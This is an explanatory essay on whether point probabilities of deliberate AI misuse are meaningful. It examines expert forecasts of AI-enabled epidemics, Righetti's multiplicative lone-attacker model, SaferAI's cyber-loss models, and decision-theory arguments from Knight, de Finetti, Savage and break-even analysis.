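# Whether numerical probabilities of deliberate AI misuse are meaningful

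## What a probability of deliberate misuse claims

Deliberate misuse of AI is harm that a person or group intentionally causes with an AI system that is working as designed. It includes a gang using a chatbot to write extortion letters, but not a company's AI agent wiping a database by mistake. Some analysts express the risk of the worst kinds of misuse as a point probability, a single number for the chance of an event. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed specialists in biology and biosecurity about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. Critics call such numbers meaningless. To judge that criticism, it helps to know what a person who gives one is claiming.

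The event has to be stated carefully. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 0.3% is a baseline probability for 2028 of an epidemic that people cause by any means, with or without AI. The median expert thought the chance would be 1.5% if LLMs could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. A reader interested in AI will mostly want the difference between the two figures. People in the field use the term "uplift" for the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the number of capable attackers, that an AI system causes.

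"Human-caused" is also wider than "deliberate". In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues ran a follow-up survey with a similar question and again got a median of 0.3%. Their definition covers laboratory leaks as well as intentional releases. If the experts in the earlier survey read the phrase the same way, their 0.3% includes accidents, and the probability of deliberate misuse is lower by an amount nobody reported.

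In ordinary risk analysis, the risk of an event combines its likelihood with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. A 0.3% yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths comes to at least 300 expected deaths a year. This is an average, and in almost every year the toll would be zero. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker lower, at 0.15% a year, but reached about 2,000 expected deaths a year, because an epidemic that took hold might kill millions. Ranking these dangers by probability alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. Expected deaths also leave out a difference that matters to many people, because a rare catastrophe can have the same expected toll as a disease that kills the same number every year.

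### Frequency and degree of belief

Suppose a manufacturer runs 10,000 valves for a year and 30 of them fail. The failure rate is 0.3%, the same number as in the survey, and its meaning is clear because there were many trials of nearly identical valves, which failed through wear. An attack, by contrast, happens because somebody decides to carry it out. The year 2028 will happen only once, and it will not much resemble 2018, when no would-be attacker had a capable chatbot to consult. There are also few past cases to count. Bioterrorist attacks have been very rare, as Righetti notes, and data on biological attacks are even scarcer than data on laboratory accidents, according to the chapter *Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Engineers developed quantitative risk assessment for built systems, such as those that contain valves. Other analysts then applied it to terrorism, and experts have argued at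 length about whether it is suitable for that purpose.

The argument is partly about what "probability" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sorts the main theories under three concepts. The first is a physical feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as the chance that a radium atom decays. The second is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, and the third is a person's degree of confidence.

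The most familiar physical reading of probability is frequency, the share of trials in which an event occurs over a long run. On this reading, 0.3% would mean that about three in every thousand years like 2028 contain such an epidemic. Nobody can observe a thousand copies of 2028, so the frequency reading, which fits the valves perfectly, does not apply here, at least not directly.

A subjective probability is a number expressing how strongly someone believes that an event will happen, given their evidence. It doesn't require the event to be repeated. A forecaster who answers 0.3% is as confident of the epidemic as of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn that holds three red balls and 997 white ones. This is a definite claim, but it describes the forecaster as well as the world. In the follow-up survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If each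 forecaster was reporting only their own confidence, those answers don't contradict each other. They conflict only if the forecasters offer them as the answer that the shared evidence supports, which is presumably what a minister or a company's safety team wants from a published estimate. We can't tell from the median of 0.3% which reading applies, because it would be the middle answer whether the forecasters were weighing the same evidence or following their temperaments.

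### Knight's distinction and deep uncertainty

Critics who say that a misuse probability treats the unknowable as if someone had measured it are usually drawing, knowingly or not, on a distinction from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight sorted probabilities by how well one can group the cases behind them. Throws of a die are alike in every respect that matters, so one can work out the chance of a six without throwing it. No two buildings are alike, but an insurer can group similar ones and count how many burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can calculate an estimate, but the decision is so nearly unique that there are too few others like it to tabulate.

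Knight kept the word "risk" for the cases that one can measure, by calculation or by counting, and called the rest "uncertainty". The point of the distinction was commercial. An insurer with thousands of policies can turn fire losses into a predictable yearly cost, and a predictable cost leaves nobody with a special profit or loss. Uncertainty cannot be pooled away like that, and Knight traced the entrepreneur's profit to it. (The narrow use of "risk" never displaced the ordinary one, likelihood combined with severity, which is how people who write about AI mostly use the word.)

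Knight called it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of the probability that an estimate like the manufacturer's is right. But he limited this claim to probability "in an objective sense", and he insisted that people in the manufacturer's position do form a probability judgement, put it as a fraction and act on it. He saw the difference between counting fires and judging a one-off venture as a matter of degree, with every gradation in between. Even where the cases are unique, one can sometimes group the same person's judgements and ask how often that person has been right, which is roughly how forecasting tournaments now pick their best performers. And where only a single instance is at issue, Knight thought the distinction between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty made no difference to conduct. Both sides of the present dispute can therefore quote the book, and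 a critic who quotes only the phrase "meaningless and fatally misleading" leaves out these concessions.

Deep uncertainty is the modern term for the harder end of Knight's scale. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy for the research organisation RAND, used the term for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that links actions to outcomes, the probabilities to use in that model, or the value to place on the outcomes.

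Deep uncertainty differs from Knight's uncertainty in two ways that bear on misuse. First, it covers the model as well as the numbers. Biologists disagree, for example, about how much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people learn through practice and cannot get from instructions. Someone who thinks tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to a home-made virus has a different model of the attack from someone who thinks it hardly matters, and averaging their percentages does not show which model is right. Second, deep uncertainty covers disagreement between people. If one expert is quite sure the probability is 0.005% and another is quite sure it is 1%, a government that has to listen to both is still in deep uncertainty.

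### Three kinds of attacker

How bad all this is depends on who is attacking, and three cases mark out the range.

Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. An AI system can help them write the malicious code or the emails that trick staff into opening it. There are many gangs and many attempts, so insurers and police can compile statistics on them. A statement about the share of hospitals that will suffer an attack next year rests on something close to Knight's fire statistics, although gangs' methods change much faster than the way houses burn.

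Righetti studied the case of a lone attacker with a pathogen. Righetti's central estimate is that about 89,000 people could already engineer a dangerous virus, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000. Hardly any of them would ever try, so there are almost no attempts to count. The estimated probability of an attack therefore depends on a very small fraction, the share of capable people who want to start an epidemic and act on the wish.

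A state programme is a government's effort to use AI in building a weapon, perhaps a biological one. A handful of officials make the decisions in secret, considering what rival governments have and how they would respond. Many states have pursued biological weapons, but each of those programmes came out of a particular government's fears and plans. Righetti left state misuse out of the estimate, treating it as a problem that needs its own analysis.

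### Four things "meaningless" can mean

Someone who calls a misuse probability meaningless may mean any of four things: that the number has no definite content, that it has content but no evidence behind it, that nobody can ever check it, or that it makes decisions worse. People tend to switch between these objections in the middle of an argument. Philosophers separate similar questions when they judge theories of probability. One criterion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Wesley Salmon is that it must be possible in principle to find out what a probability is. Another is that probability must be useful as a guide to life.

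A probability makes a definite claim only if it is clear what event it refers to. If a security firm announces "a 30% chance of a ransomware attack" without saying who would be attacked, by when, or whether an attempt blocked by the victim's software counts, the claim is too vague for evidence to support, even if the firm has excellent records. The 0.3% figure is more definite because it specifies a year and a death toll, but it is less precise than it looks because it blurs accidents and attacks. Knight's "meaningless" is also an objection about content, but it applies only to a one-off estimate offered as an objective probability, since a forecaster who offers the estimate as a degree of belief is making a definite claim.

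Suppose a columnist who has never opened a police report writes that 40% of a country's hospitals will report a ransomware attack next year. The claim is clear and anyone can check it the following January, but the columnist has no reason for saying 40% rather than 4%. Critics' main objection to estimates of AI-enabled epidemics is that they have the same flaw. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the warnings as resting on limited evidence, since no AI-enabled biological attack had yet happened and well-informed people could not agree on how much to worry. Righetti draws a parallel with nuclear terrorism, where two analysts using similar models reached vastly different conclusions. Still, forecasters have some evidence to work with. After those in the follow-up survey learned that novices with access to LLMs had done no better at three laboratory tasks than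 novices with only the internet, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates of a large outbreak and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, so the estimates responded somewhat to evidence, though the original ones may still have been far off.

A probability can be well supported by evidence even when nobody can check it against outcomes. Suppose an engineer knows from long records that each of two pumps is out of action one day in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both will be out on the same day once in 100 million days, or about once in 270,000 years. The evidence for that figure is good, though nobody will ever confirm it by waiting. The epidemic forecasts are also hard to check, and they have no long records to support them. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, neither the forecaster who said 0.005% nor the one who said 1% will be surprised.

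A probability can meet all of these criteria and still do harm. Suppose a hospital board learns, correctly, that its chance of a crippling ransomware attack next year is 2%, takes this to mean that no attack will happen, and cancels its backup system. The board would have decided better without the number. A groundless number can also help. Suppose a health ministry guesses, with no evidence, that the chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic is 1%, multiplies this by the likely deaths, and notices that it has never budgeted for a vaccine stockpile. Anyone who claims that a probability does harm has to say what the board or the ministry would have used instead, whether a range, a word such as "low", or no estimate, and show that it would have served them better.

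For AI, the decisions are mostly about whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and companies and governments have two kinds of rule for making them. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance "no more than a one-in-10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people". A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which further safeguards are required. One of Righetti's examples is a model that enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise an influenza virus, as measured in a randomised trial. Applying the risk threshold requires a probability of attack, while a company can apply the capability threshold by running the trial. But whoever chose 10% rather than 1% or 50% must have had some view of how dangerous each would be.

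## How analysts build a misuse probability

The earlier calculation for two pumps is a small example of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers split an accident into steps, give each step a probability and combine them. Righetti's figure of 0.15% a year for an epidemic started by a lone attacker comes from this kind of calculation, as do the estimates of cyberattack losses that the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025. The steps of an attack are harder to count than pump failures, though, because some of them are people's motives and decisions.

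### Six numbers for a lone attacker

Righetti counts as a lone attacker anyone who acts alone or in a group of up to five, without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. An epidemic means a contagious outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a much lower bar than the 100,000 deaths in the expert survey. The model multiplies six numbers:

1. the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment
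2. the share of them who could make a known virus under good laboratory conditions
3. the share of those who would also succeed in the real world, with suppliers and police in the way
4. the share who try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
6. the deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups, since someone with a doctorate in laboratory biology is far likelier to succeed than someone with no scientific training, but also far rarer. In the table below, an arrow leads from the baseline to a scenario in which AI has crossed two capability thresholds. The laboratory threshold is the influenza trial already mentioned, in which an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering graduates succeed. The planning threshold is a trial in which AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of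 9 on average. (In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.)

| | Laboratory biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed in the real world | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
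| Yearly chance of a release (product of the rows above) | 0.59% → 1.17% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.05% → 1.04% |

The bottom row adds up to a 0.79% yearly chance that someone releases a virus. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic about 0.16%, close to the 0.15% Righetti reports. In the AI scenario, the same steps give a 5.6% yearly chance of a release and a 1.1% yearly chance of an epidemic, compared with the 1.05% Righetti reports.

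The match is only approximate, and the third row is easy to misread. Righetti's results tables label it as the percentage who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the section that derives the numbers treats 65% and 26% as success rates. Righetti explains there that people with doctorates get the higher rate because they have a more convincing reason to buy what they need. Taking the label literally gives about 300,000 people capable of an attack, whereas Righetti reports 89,000. Treating the entries as success rates gives about 124,000, or 98,000 with the lower laboratory figure for "everyone else" that appears in one of the detailed tables. The misreading would hardly change the final probability, because it lowers the estimated danger from people with doctorates and raises it for everyone else.

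A trial could confirm only part of the sevenfold rise in the AI scenario. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate changes, from 1% to 11%, the rounded entries give an epidemic probability of 0.47% a year. Reaching 1.1% requires three further assumptions, which are plausible but which the trial would not test: that AI doubles the laboratory success rate of people with doctorates, that it raises everyone else's tenfold, and that people without doctorates become twice as willing to try once they know their odds have improved.

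Crossing the planning threshold doesn't change any number in the model. Righetti had already raised the real-world success rate, reasoning that anyone who succeeds in the laboratory must be unusually able. That adjustment should shrink when AI brings in less able people, but Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the reduction.

The scenario also changes who the likely attacker is. At baseline, about three-quarters of the risk comes from people with doctorates, while in the AI scenario about 60% comes from the graduates. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to attempt an attack.

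### Measured, extrapolated and guessed

An input is measured if somebody has counted the thing itself, and extrapolated if they have counted something similar and adjusted the result. Otherwise it is a guess, even if a careful one.

Few of this model's inputs are measured. According to US statistics, universities there award about 2,600 doctorates a year in the relevant kinds of laboratory biology and about 435,000 bachelor's degrees in science and engineering. Righetti extrapolates from these figures to the world by adding up past years' graduates, removing those who could not afford the equipment, and multiplying by about four to include other countries. Righetti also extrapolates deaths per epidemic from natural epidemics, with a central estimate of 2.5 million and a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The historical averages behind that estimate depend heavily on how one treats the very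 rare outbreaks that kill more than 100 million people.

The probability of success in the laboratory is closer to a guess. The one explicit published estimate that Righetti found gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices at most 5%. The expert survey implied about 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for graduates, and Righetti settled on 20% and 1%. The result also depends heavily on how long attackers keep trying. Righetti assumes that the number still working roughly halves each time the duration doubles, so about 32% of those who work for a month continue for three months and 8% for a year. This assumption is based mostly on past terrorist plots, many of them bombings, with a rough check against how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

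The comparisons used to estimate real-world success are just as distant. Righetti takes an upper bound of 78% from 23 elaborate heists, 18 of which succeeded, and a lower bound of 6% from 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, two of which injured their target. For attackers without doctorates, Righetti puts the chance of success at 50% in the text, 33% in the summary table and 26% in the detailed tables. The estimated 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic rests largely on private conversations with experts, so outsiders cannot check it.

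The weakest input is the share of people who try. Righetti counted past attempts to obtain biological weapons, kept the cases that might have turned to an epidemic virus, and got about 0.01 per million graduates a year. Such counts miss plots that the police stopped quietly or the plotters abandoned. For the poison ricin, public records show about one US incident every three years, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

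Righetti's other main comparison is with plots to assassinate US presidents, for which the main table and the appendix give different rates. The main table gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year), or about 0.1 per million, while the appendix gives one plot per 400 million. The appendix is right, because 32 plots since the war among an average of 175 million adults is one per roughly 430 million person-years, or about 0.002 per million. Righetti chose the final values by judgement, so correcting the error would not automatically change them. But the 0.03 per million for graduates is between the two comparisons with the main table's rate, but above both with the corrected one. Respondents to the expert survey mostly gave higher figures. Righetti found some of these absurd and treated the survey as an upper bound.

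### A tenfold change in the share who try

Because the model multiplies its factors, an error in one factor changes the result by the same proportion. If the true share of people who try is ten times Righetti's estimate in every group, the probability of an epidemic is also ten times higher.

| Yearly share who try | Baseline | Both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | 0.015% | 0.1% |
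| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Ten times the estimate | 1.5% | about 10% |

Without AI's help, the epidemic would occur once in 6,700 years or once in 67 years. Neither figure is far-fetched, since a tenfold error in either direction only reaches the edge of Righetti's 90% range for people with doctorates and for graduates. If very few people want to cause an epidemic, a world in which AI has crossed both thresholds is safer than Righetti thinks the world is now.

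However, the ratio between the columns hardly changes. Someone who distrusts every absolute figure in the table can still hold that AI multiplies the risk about sevenfold, provided that AI only doubles people's willingness to try. If AI increases willingness by more than that, the effects compound. Righetti varied only the figures for graduates and found that expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when their laboratory success rate was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when the share who try was raised to one per million. Raising both at once pushed expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

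Righetti used Monte Carlo simulation to carry the uncertainty in every input through to the result. A computer picks a random value for each input from the range the analyst considers plausible, multiplies the values, records the answer and starts again. After 100,000 rounds, the answers form a distribution. Righetti reports its median and the range that contains the middle 90% of answers, which is 0.02% to 1.4% a year at baseline and 0.15% to 13% in the AI scenario. The simulation adds no evidence, so if the ranges for the inputs are too narrow, the range for the result will be too narrow as well.

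An analyst who accepts a distribution of yearly probabilities and has to give one number for next year should give its average. For example, an analyst who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should give the event a 1% probability next year. Righetti's distribution has a long upper tail, so its average is well above its median. Righetti assumes that many of the inputs are lognormal, meaning that they form a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by the same amount. If the resulting distribution is also roughly lognormal, its average is about 0.35%, more than twice the headline median of 0.15%. The 2,000 expected deaths a year are also a median, and the corresponding average is nearer 8,000. This is why multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths does not give 2,000.

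Eleven reviewers then made their own estimates. Six were subject-matter experts and five were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year at baseline and 0.6% in the AI scenario, close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%. But the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which Righetti acknowledges may have anchored them, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Even so, some of them gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap. The groups' typical ranges spanned a factor of about ten for the number of people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

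### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Cybercrime gives analysts more to count. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of attack, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates a yearly loss in dollars:

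number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If 200 gangs each attack ten firms a year, succeed 5% of the time and cost each victim $1 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year. An AI system that raised each of the four factors by 20% would roughly double the expected loss.

Analysts further divide the chance of success into the chances of individual steps. For this, SaferAI's team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups intruders' actions under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. An attack succeeds only if every step in the model does, and the estimate for each step assumes that the one before it worked. Modest help at every step can therefore greatly increase the overall chance of success. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, the attack succeeds 33% of the time, but increasing each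 chance to 90% raises that to 59%.

Murray and colleagues drew on reports from security companies, government agencies and the police for their baseline, which assumes that attackers get no real benefit from AI, and had an expert review each model. In one small test of the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The baselines are extrapolations because records of failed attacks, which are needed to calculate a success rate, are mostly missing. Victims often keep quiet, and attackers publicise mainly their successes.

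To connect the models to AI, the team used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws that an AI system has to find, exploit or repair. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty, picked five from each benchmark, and asked experts how many attackers there would be, or how likely a given step would be to succeed, if that task were the hardest an AI system could solve. The team used the answers to convert a measurable benchmark score into a level of risk. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the score to the risk, so this link is a guess, and everything the models imply about AI depends on it.

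The experts gave their estimates through a Delphi procedure, a structured form of expert elicitation (the systematic collection of experts' judgements as numbers). Each expert first worked alone and gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The group then discussed the estimates and the reasons for them, and each expert answered again. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Modelling a single scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert per round and took weeks or months, so the team used the procedure for only one of its nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, the team had an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

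A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates, taking all the inputs for each round from the same expert. This kept a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates together, instead of averaging out the pessimism by mixing them with other experts' estimates.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected losses exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They were higher still in almost every scenario for a hypothetical system that could solve all the tasks. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The largest increase with existing systems was for phishing by amateurs. This is a problem because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is most of what phishing involves.

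In the two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated losses fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall seems to be an artefact. The baseline ranges had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges. Cutting off that tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, so the espionage result is weak evidence about how AI affects spies.

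Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities for individual steps differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower, and the gap in the estimated increase in total losses could exceed a factor of ten. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of difficulty.

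Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using them for comparisons, such as ranking which risks to tackle first. But the ranking will also be wrong if the simulated experts understate the number of attackers more in some scenarios than in others.

### What the multiplication leaves out

In SaferAI's models, experts can raise the number of attackers as AI improves, but the models do not tie that number to the attackers' chance of success. Murray and colleagues point out that one would expect better odds to attract more people. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with 100 gangs succeeding 10% of the time, or strong, with 300 gangs succeeding 30% of the time, and each gang makes one attempt. The expected number of successful attacks is the average of 10 and 90, which is 50. An analyst who treats the two factors as independent multiplies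 the average number of gangs, 200, by the average success rate, 20%, and gets 40. Righetti dealt with the same problem by hand, doubling the share of people who try in the AI scenario, which is a crude adjustment but in the right direction.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also warn that the models probably understate the tails, the rare attacks that do enormous damage. The experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, and people find it hard to picture an average that depends on extremes. If 999 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $2 billion, the average is about $3 million, but an expert who thinks of a typical attack will say $1 million. They recommend modelling the rare attacks separately.

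The choice of scenarios is biased towards familiar kinds of attack. The team's lists of attackers, targets and methods allowed 560 combinations, which it narrowed down partly by asking which had been common in the past. It argues that wholly new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The arithmetic adds to this bias because it multiplies a baseline number of attempts by the increase expected from AI. For a kind of attack that does not yet happen, the baseline is zero, so the result is zero too. An analyst then has to invent an absolute number, which is much harder than judging whether AI will double an existing one. The cyber models also mostly leave out how defenders would respond.

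The nine results also do not add up to a total. The team narrowed each scenario to make it definite enough to estimate, and together the scenarios only sample the range of possible attacks. Righetti's model has the same limitation. It omits states, larger groups and every weapon other than an epidemic virus, so Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI. A company therefore cannot use either project to determine whether a new model keeps the total risk of misuse below a given limit.

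### Using the steps without the answer

Even a health official who looks at the guesses behind the 0.15% and rejects the figure outright can use the list of steps to see what people disagree about. Two experts whose final figures differ by a factor of 100 may agree on how hard the laboratory work is and disagree only about how many people want to start an epidemic. A laboratory trial with novices would not help settle that disagreement, but police and intelligence files might. If the experts disagree about laboratory skill instead, the trial is worth funding.

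Publishing the steps also lets other people find mistakes. Readers can check the rate of presidential assassination plots, which would have been impossible if Righetti had only stated that the risk was 0.15%, or "low". Individual steps can also be tested. Murray and colleagues argue that if a cyber model implies AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses then show no change, something in the model is wrong and its builders should look for the error. A prediction of "significantly" more damage would be too vague to test this way.

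Dividing an attack into more steps does not always improve the estimate. When asked whether a state's hackers can get into a network, an expert draws on everything they know about such attacks. If the analyst asks only about five particular ways in, the expert's answers will leave out any others. Experts may also picture different methods when they estimate the same step, and their combined answers can then describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

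A list of steps can also help officials choose between safeguards. In Righetti's AI scenario, a safeguard that cut the graduates' success in the laboratory from 11% to 5.5% would lower the risk of an epidemic by about 30%, based on the rounded entries. The reduction would be the same if the share of people who try were ten times higher or lower in every group, so two officials who disagree about how many would-be attackers exist can still agree that this safeguard is better than one that cuts the risk by 10%. But whether a 30% cut is worth its cost depends on how large the original risk was.

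## Whether every decision implies a probability

Defenders of numerical estimates base their strongest argument on the fact that a health official may have to decide whether to pay for a safeguard before anyone has counted the would-be attackers. In deciding, the official acts as if the risk either is or is not large enough to justify the price. They argue that either choice relies on a probability, and that stating it at least lets other people check it. The argument draws on an old idea in the philosophy of probability, that people's choices show how strongly they believe something.

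### Beliefs as betting prices

In the 1920s and 1930s the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed measuring beliefs by the bets a person would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out de Finetti's version. A ticket costs qS and pays a stake S if some claim is true. A person's degree of belief in the claim is the fraction q, called the betting quotient, that they consider fair, meaning that they would as readily sell the ticket at that price as buy it. A forecaster who thinks $300 is the fair price for a ticket that pays $100,000 if people cause an epidemic in 2028 has a degree of belief of 0.3%.

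This definition limits which probabilities a person can sensibly combine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a degree of belief of 51% in a claim and also 51% in its opposite. That person would pay 51 cents for each of two tickets, one that pays $1 if the claim is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. The tickets cost $1.02 together and exactly one will pay, so the buyer loses two cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book.

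A forecaster who loses track of the difference between attacks and accidents can be made to lose money in the same way. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance that the first human-caused epidemic of 2028 is deliberate at 0.2%, the chance that it is accidental at 0.2%, and the chance of any human-caused epidemic that year at 0.3%. A dealer sells the forecaster a $100,000 ticket on each cause for $200 apiece, and buys from the forecaster a $100,000 ticket that covers both causes for $300. The forecaster has now paid $100 more than they received. If there is no epidemic, no ticket pays. If there is one, the forecaster collects $100,000 on one ticket and owes $100,000 on another. The forecaster loses $100 either way because the chances of the two causes add up to 0.4%, not 0.3%.

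According to the Dutch book theorem, anyone whose betting quotients break the rules of probability is open to a trap of this kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of the argument, the conclusion is that people's degrees of belief ought to obey those rules. The rules require only consistency, which the forecaster could achieve with 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, or equally with 10%, 20% and 30%.

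The argument also assumes that the forecaster has one price for both buying and selling. A cautious forecaster might pay no more than $5 for the epidemic ticket and refuse to sell it for less than $1,000. (These prices correspond to probabilities of 0.005% and 1%, the bounds of the middle half of forecasts in the follow-up survey.) At any price in between, the forecaster doesn't trade. Nobody can use that gap to guarantee the forecaster a loss, yet no single number describes what the forecaster believes. Defenders of numbers answer that a government, unlike a bettor, can't decline to choose, because it either funds the safeguard this year or leaves it unfunded.

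### What Savage proved

The American statistician Leonard Savage started from choices of every kind instead of betting prices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He defined an option as a full account of what would happen in each possible state of the world. If we buy a vaccine stockpile, for instance, we spend the money and fewer people die if an epidemic comes, and we only spend the money if it doesn't.

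Savage's theorem concerns a person who has preferences among all such options, including imaginary ones. If the preferences obey seven axioms, there is exactly one way of assigning probabilities to events, together with a scale of values for outcomes, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected value on that scale. The person need not calculate anything. The theorem shows only that their choices match those of somebody who does. Five of the axioms carry most of the content:

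- The person can rank any two options, and the rankings never run in a circle.
- If two options have the same result should a certain event occur, what that result is makes no difference to the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- An outcome that is better than another in one state of the world is better in every state.
- Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
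- However terrible an outcome is, one can attach it to an event so unlikely that it no longer reverses a preference.

The other two require that the person prefers something to something else, and deal with options that have infinitely many possible outcomes.

People who reject numbers for deliberate misuse can reject several of these axioms without being obviously unreasonable. An official who has read conflicting reports on home-made viruses may have no ranking of two biosecurity programmes, and tossing a coin because someone has to choose doesn't create one. Someone who would not accept any chance of human extinction, however small, in return for a small saving violates the last axiom on the list. Defenders of the axioms can reply that people who break them will make choices they regret, but they have to show this case by case.

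Savage's theorem also doesn't identify the right probability. Two analysts can obey every axiom even if one acts on a 0.005% chance of an epidemic and the other on a 50% chance.

### The break-even probability

Policy analysts use a much simpler version of the argument, which needs only one decision and some arithmetic. Let p be the yearly probability of an attack and L the loss it would cause. A safeguard costs C a year and removes a fraction r of the expected loss. Without the safeguard, the expected yearly loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still expects to lose (1 − r)pL. The safeguard is worth buying when

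C + (1 − r)pL < pL

which rearranges to

p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which the safeguard's expected benefit equals its cost.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme for detecting outbreaks early would cost $200 million a year and halve the loss from any epidemic that people cause, and that such an epidemic would otherwise cost $100 billion. The programme would save $50 billion if one happened, so it pays for itself if the chance of that is above 0.4% a year ($200 million divided by $50 billion). A minister who says it isn't worth the money is acting as if the chance were lower.

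At the median expert's baseline probability of 0.3%, the programme would prevent an expected $150 million of losses a year, $50 million less than it costs. At 1.5%, the experts' estimate if LLMs match top virologists, it would prevent an expected $750 million a year.

A filter built into an AI model can remove only the risk that the model adds, which is about 1.2 percentage points if LLMs reach the virologists' level, based on the experts' median estimates. A $200 million filter that halved that added risk would still be worth buying.

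### Break-even analysis in security regulation

The method appeals to regulators because they can often estimate a rule's cost but not the chance of the attack it guards against. The US Office of Management and Budget recommends it where agencies cannot put a figure on important benefits. The recommendation is in Circular A-4, a 2003 guide to analysing regulations, which the White House ordered reinstated in 2025. Agencies using the method ask how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile (Circular A-4, as quoted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks*, 2018).

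Critics of security spending have used the same arithmetic. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) examined the $75 billion a year that US governments had added to domestic security spending since 2001. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%, which they considered generous. They then calculated how many attacks of a given size would have to occur each year without the new spending to justify it. For attacks costing $100 million each, the result is $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year.

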